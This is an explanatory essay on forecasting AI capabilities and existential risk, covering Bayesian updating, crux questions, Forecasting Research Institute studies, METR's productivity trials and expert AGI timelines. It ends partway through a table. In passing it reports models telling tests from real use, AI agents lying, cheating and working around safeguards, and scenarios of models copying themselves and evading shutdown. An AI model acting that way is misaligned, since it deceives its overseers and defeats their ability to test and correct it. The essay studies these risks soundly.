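# Forecasting and deciding when uncertainty about AI capabilities and risks stays unresolved for years

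## Why a decisive answer about AI may come late

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning probabilities to statements about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to choose rules, investments and precautions. People who forecast AI often wait much longer to learn whether they were right than weather forecasters, who find out within a day. On some of the largest questions, especially how dangerous very capable systems would be, people may agree on an answer only after they have made the decisions that depended on it.

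In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. He uses this admittedly imprecise number to show how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He argues that people will therefore have to act without the answer, and he would pause AI development now.

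Policymakers meet the same difficulty with less drastic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime. Several AI companies faced a small version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, without knowing how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

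### Probability, evidence and uncertainty

Irving's 50% is a degree of belief, because we have no record of other civilisations building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) from which to calculate a survival rate. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects something. Somebody who puts 25% on a claim expects it about as much as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack.

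Forecasters give a distribution for a date or a length of time because a single number leaves out too much. A distribution spreads the probability over all the possible values, and the median is the value with half of the probability below it and half above. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the "diffusion gap", the time that capable AI will need to spread into general use. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. His median is therefore ten years, but that figure alone leaves out the 25% chance of a gap shorter than three years.

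Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for changing a degree of belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a test result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however striking it looks.

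A decisive signal is evidence strong enough to bring informed people with different starting views into agreement. The further apart they start, the stronger the evidence has to be, and on AI they start very far apart. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, with a median of 10%.

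Irving also does not expect his estimate to drop below 10% or climb above 90% before humanity has either survived or failed to, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language account of remarks in the British Express. Moving from 50% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, so in effect he expects everything people learn before then to add up to no more than that. The table applies a ratio of 9 to the three survey answers and shows the ratio each person would need to reach 95%.

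| Starting probability | Starting odds | After evidence with a ratio of 9 | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 8% | 1,881 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 50% | 171 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 75% | 57 |

The strongest evidence Irving expects would leave the three researchers at 8%, 50% and 75%, further apart in percentage points than they began. The table also makes agreement look easier than it would be, because it assumes that all three accept the same likelihood ratio.

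According to Glavred, Irving explained that some years ago he could say only that the chance lay between 10% and 90%, and that he later decided the honest course was to take the middle, 50%. That number differs from a coin's 50%, which rests on known odds. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds from theory or long records, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for calculating them. An insurer pricing a motorist's policy faces risk. Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, as when a government asks whether superintelligence would escape human control.

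The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this difference makes the numbers unfit to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of a 2024 essay, they ask where such a probability could come from. It could come from past cases. An insurer has records of thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might shift its estimate by 20%. For extinction through AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A probability could also come from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but there is no such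 theory for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, since reasonable people can reject them. That is a good argument against basing a law on the 50% figure, but it doesn't supply a lower figure to use instead. They also acknowledge that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late.

### Four causes of delay

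An answer can come late because the event is far off, the question is vague, experts read the same evidence differently, or the answer arrives together with the harm. Several of these causes can affect the same question, but they need different remedies.

The plainest reason is that the predicted events may be far off. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, cite a 2023 survey in which the median expert expected the full automation of labour in 2116. Hardly anyone who answered will live to see whether that forecast was right. Such long waits also keep forecasters from building up a record, and the RAND researchers list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But forecasts have moved closer. A year earlier the median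 answer to the same question was 2164, and some heads of leading AI companies now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the RAND study defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. Distance would be only a small part of the problem on the dates given by Geoffrey Irving, who expects superintelligence in two or three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20, according to a podcast summary by 80,000 Hours (2026), *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*.

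Vague wording can do as much damage. In the survey with a median forecast of 2116 for full automation, the median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The descriptions sound alike, but the answers are 69 years apart, partly because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even under one definition, Sarma and colleagues note, a change of phrasing can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A vague question may also stay open after the event. In late 2025, leading systems could answer science questions at the level of a doctoral student but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, so two people with different ideas of AGI could look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Forecasters guard against this by writing rules beforehand for how a question will be resolved, or given an agreed answer.

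Experts still disagree even when a question is well worded. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about both timelines and risks. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement that he and Dario Amodei sketched on a blackboard in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI, and still have. Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a "phase shift" somewhere between human level and superintelligence, after which good behaviour at lower levels would guarantee little.

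Bayes' rule shows why Amodei and Irving still disagree years later. Amodei thinks a current model is noticeably more likely to behave well if the method will work for superintelligence than if it won't, so he counts good behaviour as support. Irving thinks a current model could easily behave well in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and even a hundred well-behaved models would barely change his mind. People also disagree about what failures show. Irving recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, which avoided racist remarks when it answered factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after some training on poetry. His interviewer replied that Sparrow was a weak model and that better ones should apply a rule learned in prose to verse. Irving agrees that generalisation may well improve with capability, but thinks developers are relying on it too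 much.

Outsiders have no easy way to settle such a dispute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried he should be. Until recently he worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI.

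The delay is hardest to fix when the answer and the harm arrive together. If a superintelligent system turned on people, they would learn that it was dangerous too late to act on the answer. In ordinary development, according to the podcast summary from 80,000 Hours, developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) may be irreversible. Tests before release should give earlier warning, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Both a safe model and a dangerous model that recognises the test will pass, which pushes the likelihood ratio of a pass towards 1.

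### Capability questions and risk questions

These delays mostly don't affect questions about capability. Someone can give a system a task and see whether it succeeds, and a failure does little harm. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and many other capability questions of 2025 and 2026 were resolved sooner than forecasters expected. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), connect them to the internet and let them run without human oversight, and people have since done so.

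Researchers have made less progress on questions about risk, and that progress has been uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and in cybersecurity, but when they wrote, it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Researchers rely on models, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers that depend on future capabilities.

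Capability results are relevant to the risk questions. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the TIME essay, Irving thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning in coordination with other agents. Researchers can test for each of these. But a system with all four would still need a reason to use them against people, and capability tests provide little evidence about whether it would have one. A new result can therefore settle whether a system has a particular skill while leaving the overall risk about as uncertain as before.

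### Whether agreement could come in time

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, starts from a similar worry to Irving's but is more hopeful. She works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She compares science to a court. Courts exclude hearsay, even though a rumour may be good evidence in the Bayesian sense, and scientists likewise admit only certain kinds of evidence and argument. This makes science slower than an ideal reasoner and slower than some far-sighted individuals. But it lets people who will never agree on their starting probabilities agree on which evidence is strong enough, with likelihood ratios in the hundreds or thousands, to bring a sceptic and a pessimist together.

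Cotra uses climate science to show how slow this can be. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. Something like a scientific consensus took about another eighty years to form, and the United Nations' climate panel published its first assessment 94 years after his estimate. AI research has far less time. METR ran a randomised trial in which the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced open-source programmers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked, because participants feared having to do their normal tasks without AI and so dropped out or changed the work they brought.

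Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that science's cautious norms will get people killed in the case of AI, but she is wary of loosening them. She guesses that a government with lower standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. That is why she has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, though she disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is.

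She is hopeful because of how AI has developed. There are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task, whereas much speculative writing ten or fifteen years ago imagined superintelligence arriving with no warning. With every new model, more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously, and a lot of easy and useful research has yet to be done. She adds that consensus is whatever the relevant scientists agree on, and that they reach it partly through argument and by noticing whose predictions come true, as well as through experiment. She doubts that the evidence on AI will ever be as solid as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer. But she thinks it could in time become solid enough to support serious technical standards, with the speed of AI progress helping consensus form faster.

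Irving would reply that the accumulating evidence is a poor guide to more capable systems. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies all plan some mixture of training good character into their models, having models help supervise stronger models, and monitoring the results. He thinks this could work. But every result so far comes from systems that fall short of people in important ways, in training environments that people can still check, and he expects things to change once the systems become more capable than their supervisors.

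One proposed safeguard has two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Irving says that in current experiments the models' accuracy falls after a couple of turns, while human debaters can keep going for hours. Researchers who study these short exchanges are not yet studying what a superintelligent system would do.

Irving does not think research is hopeless, and one of his examples shows that some evidence can come early, without a superintelligent system. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found they could win with an argument so long and tangled that even an honest opponent who suspected a flaw could not find it. Barnes had fixed other weaknesses in the procedure but got stuck on this one, and Irving says nobody has a good solution yet. His organisation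 hopes to find more such obstacles through mathematics and small experiments. Researchers may well prove early that a safety method fails, but proving that one works above human level is much harder while AI is still below that level.

Irving and Cotra disagree about whether today's AI systems are representative of later ones. In climate science, the early evidence was roughly representative. The first measurable warming had the same cause as the warming still to come, so scientists could learn about the large effect from the small one. If AI is similar, Cotra's thousands of examples are the beginning of a consensus. If Irving is right about the phase shift, most of those examples have a likelihood ratio near 1 on his question, and collecting more will not help much.

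Cotra and Irving are also hoping for agreement about different things. Cotra wants enough agreement to justify technical standards, and the behavior of current AI agents may be enough to produce it. Irving wants agreement about whether humanity would survive superintelligence. Researchers could reach Cotra's kind of consensus within a few years, and governments could write standards based on it, while the same researchers still gave answers to Irving's question ranging from 1% to 90%.

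## Choosing questions that give evidence early

Irving and Cotra disagree about how much today's AI systems reveal about later ones, but both want evidence before the danger arrives. To find it, forecasters break a question that will stay open for decades into related questions that can be answered sooner. One of these is a crux if its answer would change someone's view of the larger question. Forecasters define the target, list possible cruxes, estimate how much each answer would change the forecast, and keep the questions that could change a decision.

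### From a distant question to nearer ones

The event being forecast needs a definition that people with opposite views would apply in the same way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, asked about "existential catastrophe" by 2100. It defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. When the study asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median answer was 1%, about ten times their median for existential catastrophe.

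Forecasters can list events that would change their forecasts. Most of these events start out vague, such as "major progress in interpretability" (the study of how models work inside), so someone has to turn them into questions with a date and a rule for answering yes or no.

The third step takes some arithmetic. Call the distant event U and the possible crux c. P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens, and P(U|not c) is its probability if c does not happen. The expected movement is the average distance the forecast will travel when the answer arrives:

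expected movement = P(c) × |P(U|c) − P(U)| + P(not c) × |P(U|not c) − P(U)|

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. She also sees a 20% chance that by 2030 testers will find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if they do, she will raise her forecast to 26%. These three numbers fix the fourth, because her two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the one she holds now:

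0.10 = 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × P(U|not c), so P(U|not c) = 0.06

A yes would raise her estimate by 16 percentage points and a no would lower it by 4. The expected size of the change is 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

Each half of that sum comes to 0.032, and the halves are always equal for a consistent forecaster. So if one answer would move her forecast much further than the other, that answer must be the less likely one. This is why dramatic events often make poor cruxes. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would push her forecast to 60% has an expected movement of only 1 point. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately. They are worth watching for, but in most years a forecaster will learn almost nothing from them.

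Percentage points also make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial, although it doubles the risk. The institute's researchers therefore use a logarithmic measure and report the share of a person's uncertainty about U that the answer to a question would remove on average. An answer that revealed the truth about U would remove all of it. The crux in the example would remove about 9%, a useful comparison for the results below.

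However far a question is expected to move a forecast, it is useful to someone with a decision to make only if its answer could change that decision and would arrive in time. Suppose a ministry shares the 10% forecast and would require licences for new models if the figure rose above 20%. An answer to the self-copying question could raise it that far. A second question has a 50% chance of a yes, which would move the forecast to 18%, while a no would move it to 2%. Its expected movement is larger, at 8 points, but neither answer would change what the ministry does.

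Forecasters have often failed to connect their questions to decisions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere (2023) looked at a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus that opened with questions about the number of research papers on language processing, the software industry's share of the US economy and the price of graphics chips. He could not connect them to any pending decision. He suggests questions such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though he concedes that these are harder to write well.

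An answer can also be good evidence about a danger without being a good guide to how to respond. Most participants in the institute's study seem to have given conditional forecasts that reflected everything they would infer about the world from an event. A forecaster might raise her estimate of the risk if Congress passed strict AI rules, because only alarming developments would have led Congress to pass them, and still think the rules themselves reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend that a ministry choosing a policy ask how the forecast would change under each option.

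### What two opposed groups would learn by 2030

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to look for cruxes. The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

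Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. In these meetings, each had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the 33 most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and allotted about an hour each to four questions.

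These discussions barely changed either group's forecasts. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, because in surveys each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

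The table shows six of the questions. "Risk" means the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's forecasts would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
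| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
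| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The question about alignment researchers would remove 2.4% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty, and the one about superforecasters would remove 1.2% of the median sceptic's. Sceptics saw no reason to change their minds if alignment researchers did. The median member of either group would learn nothing about this risk from other popular topics, including economic growth and compulsory testing. Individuals would learn more from questions that suited them. Half of the concerned participants had at least one question that would remove 5% or more of their uncertainty, and half of the sceptics had one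 that would remove nearly 10%, about as much as the invented crux above.

The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their forecasts closer, so Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much each answer would narrow the gap. The question that did best on this measure asked whether METR, or a group like it, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. In the researchers' example of a typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer were yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If the answer were no, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

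Blake gave a 15% chance that the answer would be yes, and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap between the two forecasts is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On their logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. This small reduction depends on giving Blake's probability some weight. Using Yael's probability alone, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she cannot consistently expect her own forecast to fall.

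Some answers would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. If the five alignment researchers do not become less worried, which both groups thought more likely than not, the concerned participants will worry more and the sceptics will not change their views.

This is partly because someone who gives a probability of 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, so sceptics were bound to expect small changes in their forecasts. The groups also disagreed about things that hardly any event before 2030 could settle. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics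 assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

The institute also acknowledges that better questions may exist and has invited readers to find them. Its researchers did not ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, which could change their views much more than any single answer.

### Asking experts for warning signs

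The institute had meanwhile tried another way of finding questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. The outcome here was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees estimated the probability of this outcome, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate a good deal. Most interviewers traced one path of worsening signs through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000.

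A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions. For each question, they considered several wordings and looked for cases where the rules would give a yes even though what the expert had in mind had not happened, or a no even though it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, because such questions have little expected movement.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. Their quick answers helped the researchers choose a shortlist, and the same eight spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The survey software checked that their probabilities were consistent. For example, if someone said that c had a 50% chance and would raise the risk to 10%, the risk today could not be below 5%, so the software prompted them to revise their answers if they had put it lower.

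For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of these ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of them asked whether AI systems would by then be shutting many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or by keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Learning the answer would remove 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

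This comparison makes the interviews look somewhat better than they were. The researchers were looking for questions about extinction, while people on forecasting platforms choose whatever interests them, and the eight people who did the final rating had also helped to pick the shortlist. The one-minute screening was unreliable too. The highest-rated question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, yet it had failed the screening and got back in only through a later survey.

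The interviews did change the subject matter. Alignment and harm from AI made up 40% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 19% in a larger set from the platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public. It also collects forecasts of extinction given each possible answer to those indicators, so more than eight people can now say how each answer would change their forecast.

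All these figures are people's guesses about their own future opinions. McCaslin and colleagues want to check back with the forecasters when the questions resolve in 2030 to see whether they change their minds as they predicted.

### Scaling, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues offer a more recent list of cruxes for forecasts of when AGI will arrive and what will follow. They give no probabilities, so nobody can yet rank the cruxes by how far each is likely to move a forecast. But they describe what each side expects, which gives a rough idea of which observations would favor one side over the other.

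Their first crux is whether AI companies can reach AGI by training today's kinds of models with more computing power and data. Supporters point out that performance has improved predictably as models have grown by several orders of magnitude. Doubters think current designs lack something essential, such as a model of how the world works, and that developers will run short of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Higher scores on familiar tests won't settle this, because both sides expect them. The RAND researchers would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and carry out long tasks. If they can, the doubters' case will be much weaker.

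Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is a harder case. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but researchers in Denmark found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. People who expect rapid change think that highly capable systems will remove the obstacles to their own adoption, so they don't see slow progress today as evidence against their view. People who expect slow change compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. Each side can explain both facts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sarma and colleagues accept that this crux may stay open until businesses and regulators have to deal with much more capable systems.

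The third disagreement is about takeoff, the speed at which AI improves once it reaches human level. If AI systems can do most AI research, they might make years of progress in months. Some people expect a slower climb with visible effects at each stage, and others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas will hold progress back for a decade or more. The most direct evidence would be the share of leading AI research that AI systems do themselves, along with METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. A rising share would still be ambiguous, since companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace. The companies also hold the best data, and a rapid takeoff could begin inside them before outsiders noticed.

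A crux for one forecast can be useless for another. Economic growth is central to the argument about diffusion, but the institute's participants did not see growth of 4% a year as evidence about existential risk. They disagreed about what growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would mean. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close. Someone planning for unemployment has reason to watch diffusion closely, while someone deciding how soon to pay for safety research can learn more from the disputes about scaling and takeoff.

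### When the indicator stops working

Even a well-chosen question depends on a measurement that may stop being useful before the question is resolved. AI forecasters often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. The leading models then all scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them well.

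Scores can also rise because the test questions appear in a model's training data, since the model may then reproduce answers that it could not work out. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment on MMLU in which GPT-4 correctly filled in a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions were in its training data. Companies sometimes fund the tests as well. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Test-makers can protect a benchmark by keeping some questions secret or writing new ones every month, but a forecaster who wrote a forecasting question about the old version may then have to decide whether the new one still counts.

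Definitions can similarly miss what they are meant to measure. Sempere considers the amount of computation that a dollar buys. If a chip-maker invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends the money on the chip-maker's chips, it is unclear what the start-up really paid. Automation is also hard to measure. A restaurant owner may design a new menu around machines instead of having machines cook the old one, and then a count of automated kitchen jobs misses much of the change. Sempere's remedy, which he takes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. One bad definition then does less damage, though the extra questions take more work to write and can be dull to answer.

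Experiments can fail because people change their behaviour. This happened when METR tried to repeat the programming trial that Cotra describes. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

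In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include zero. METR does not trust either estimate. More developers than before chose not to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

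Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If she leaves those four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if the remaining tasks are assigned at random.

METR is considering several fixes, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding tasks, but the programmers would no longer be working on tasks they had chosen themselves. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout would also help with the choice of tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. Shorter trials with better pay might keep more people in the study.

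Forecasters can allow for such failures when they rank questions. If a study has a 30% chance of ending without a usable result, the expected movement in the first example falls from 0.064 to about 0.045, provided that failure is equally likely whatever the true answer is. That condition did not hold for METR's trial, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least likely to take part. The trial's breakdown was therefore evidence that the tools had become more useful, but only weak evidence, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 and programmers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

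## Setting a starting forecast when experts disagree

A forecaster who has chosen her questions still needs a starting probability. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasters should respond to lasting expert disagreement about when AI will transform the world with a distribution wide enough to take all the experts' views seriously. He thinks most people should not copy the expert they find most convincing.

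### Why disagreement calls for a wide distribution

Ord's first reason is that a narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who expects a different date is mistaken. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other's view to be more accurate about half the time. AI experts also come from many fields, and no single person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

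His other reason is that most experts already have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI early. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

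A policymaker who hears only "four years" from Kokotajlo will probably think he means three to five. She won't learn that he gives a 10% chance to the next year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

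Giving forecasts as single years also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another answers that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord accepts both statements. He forecasts transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away (2029 to 2126), with about 10% on each side. He sees about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so he thinks slow projects can still be worth starting.

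The argument from disagreement is strongest when experts have reached their views separately, and many have not. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI (AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, though he prefers a colleague's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Treating Alexander and the group as separate experts would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. Alexander also follows something like Ord's advice. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly because smart people he disagrees with think AGI could take that long.

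Ord's argument also leaves open where a forecaster should centre her probability, even if she accepts that she should spread it out. Kokotajlo and Ord both have broad distributions, yet Kokotajlo gives 50% to the years up to 2030 and Ord gives about 20% to the next five years. A government deciding what to do before 2031 would still have to choose between those numbers or combine them.

### The expert panel's forecast for AGI

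A panel offers a wider sample of opinion than a few well-known experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI.

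The question defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional could in 2025. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post summarises this loosely as "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sets a higher standard of skill and leaves out the cost limit.

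The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that date already assumes arrival before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption:

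- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to the different questions may come from different people.

| Forecaster | Event | Early date | Even chance | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
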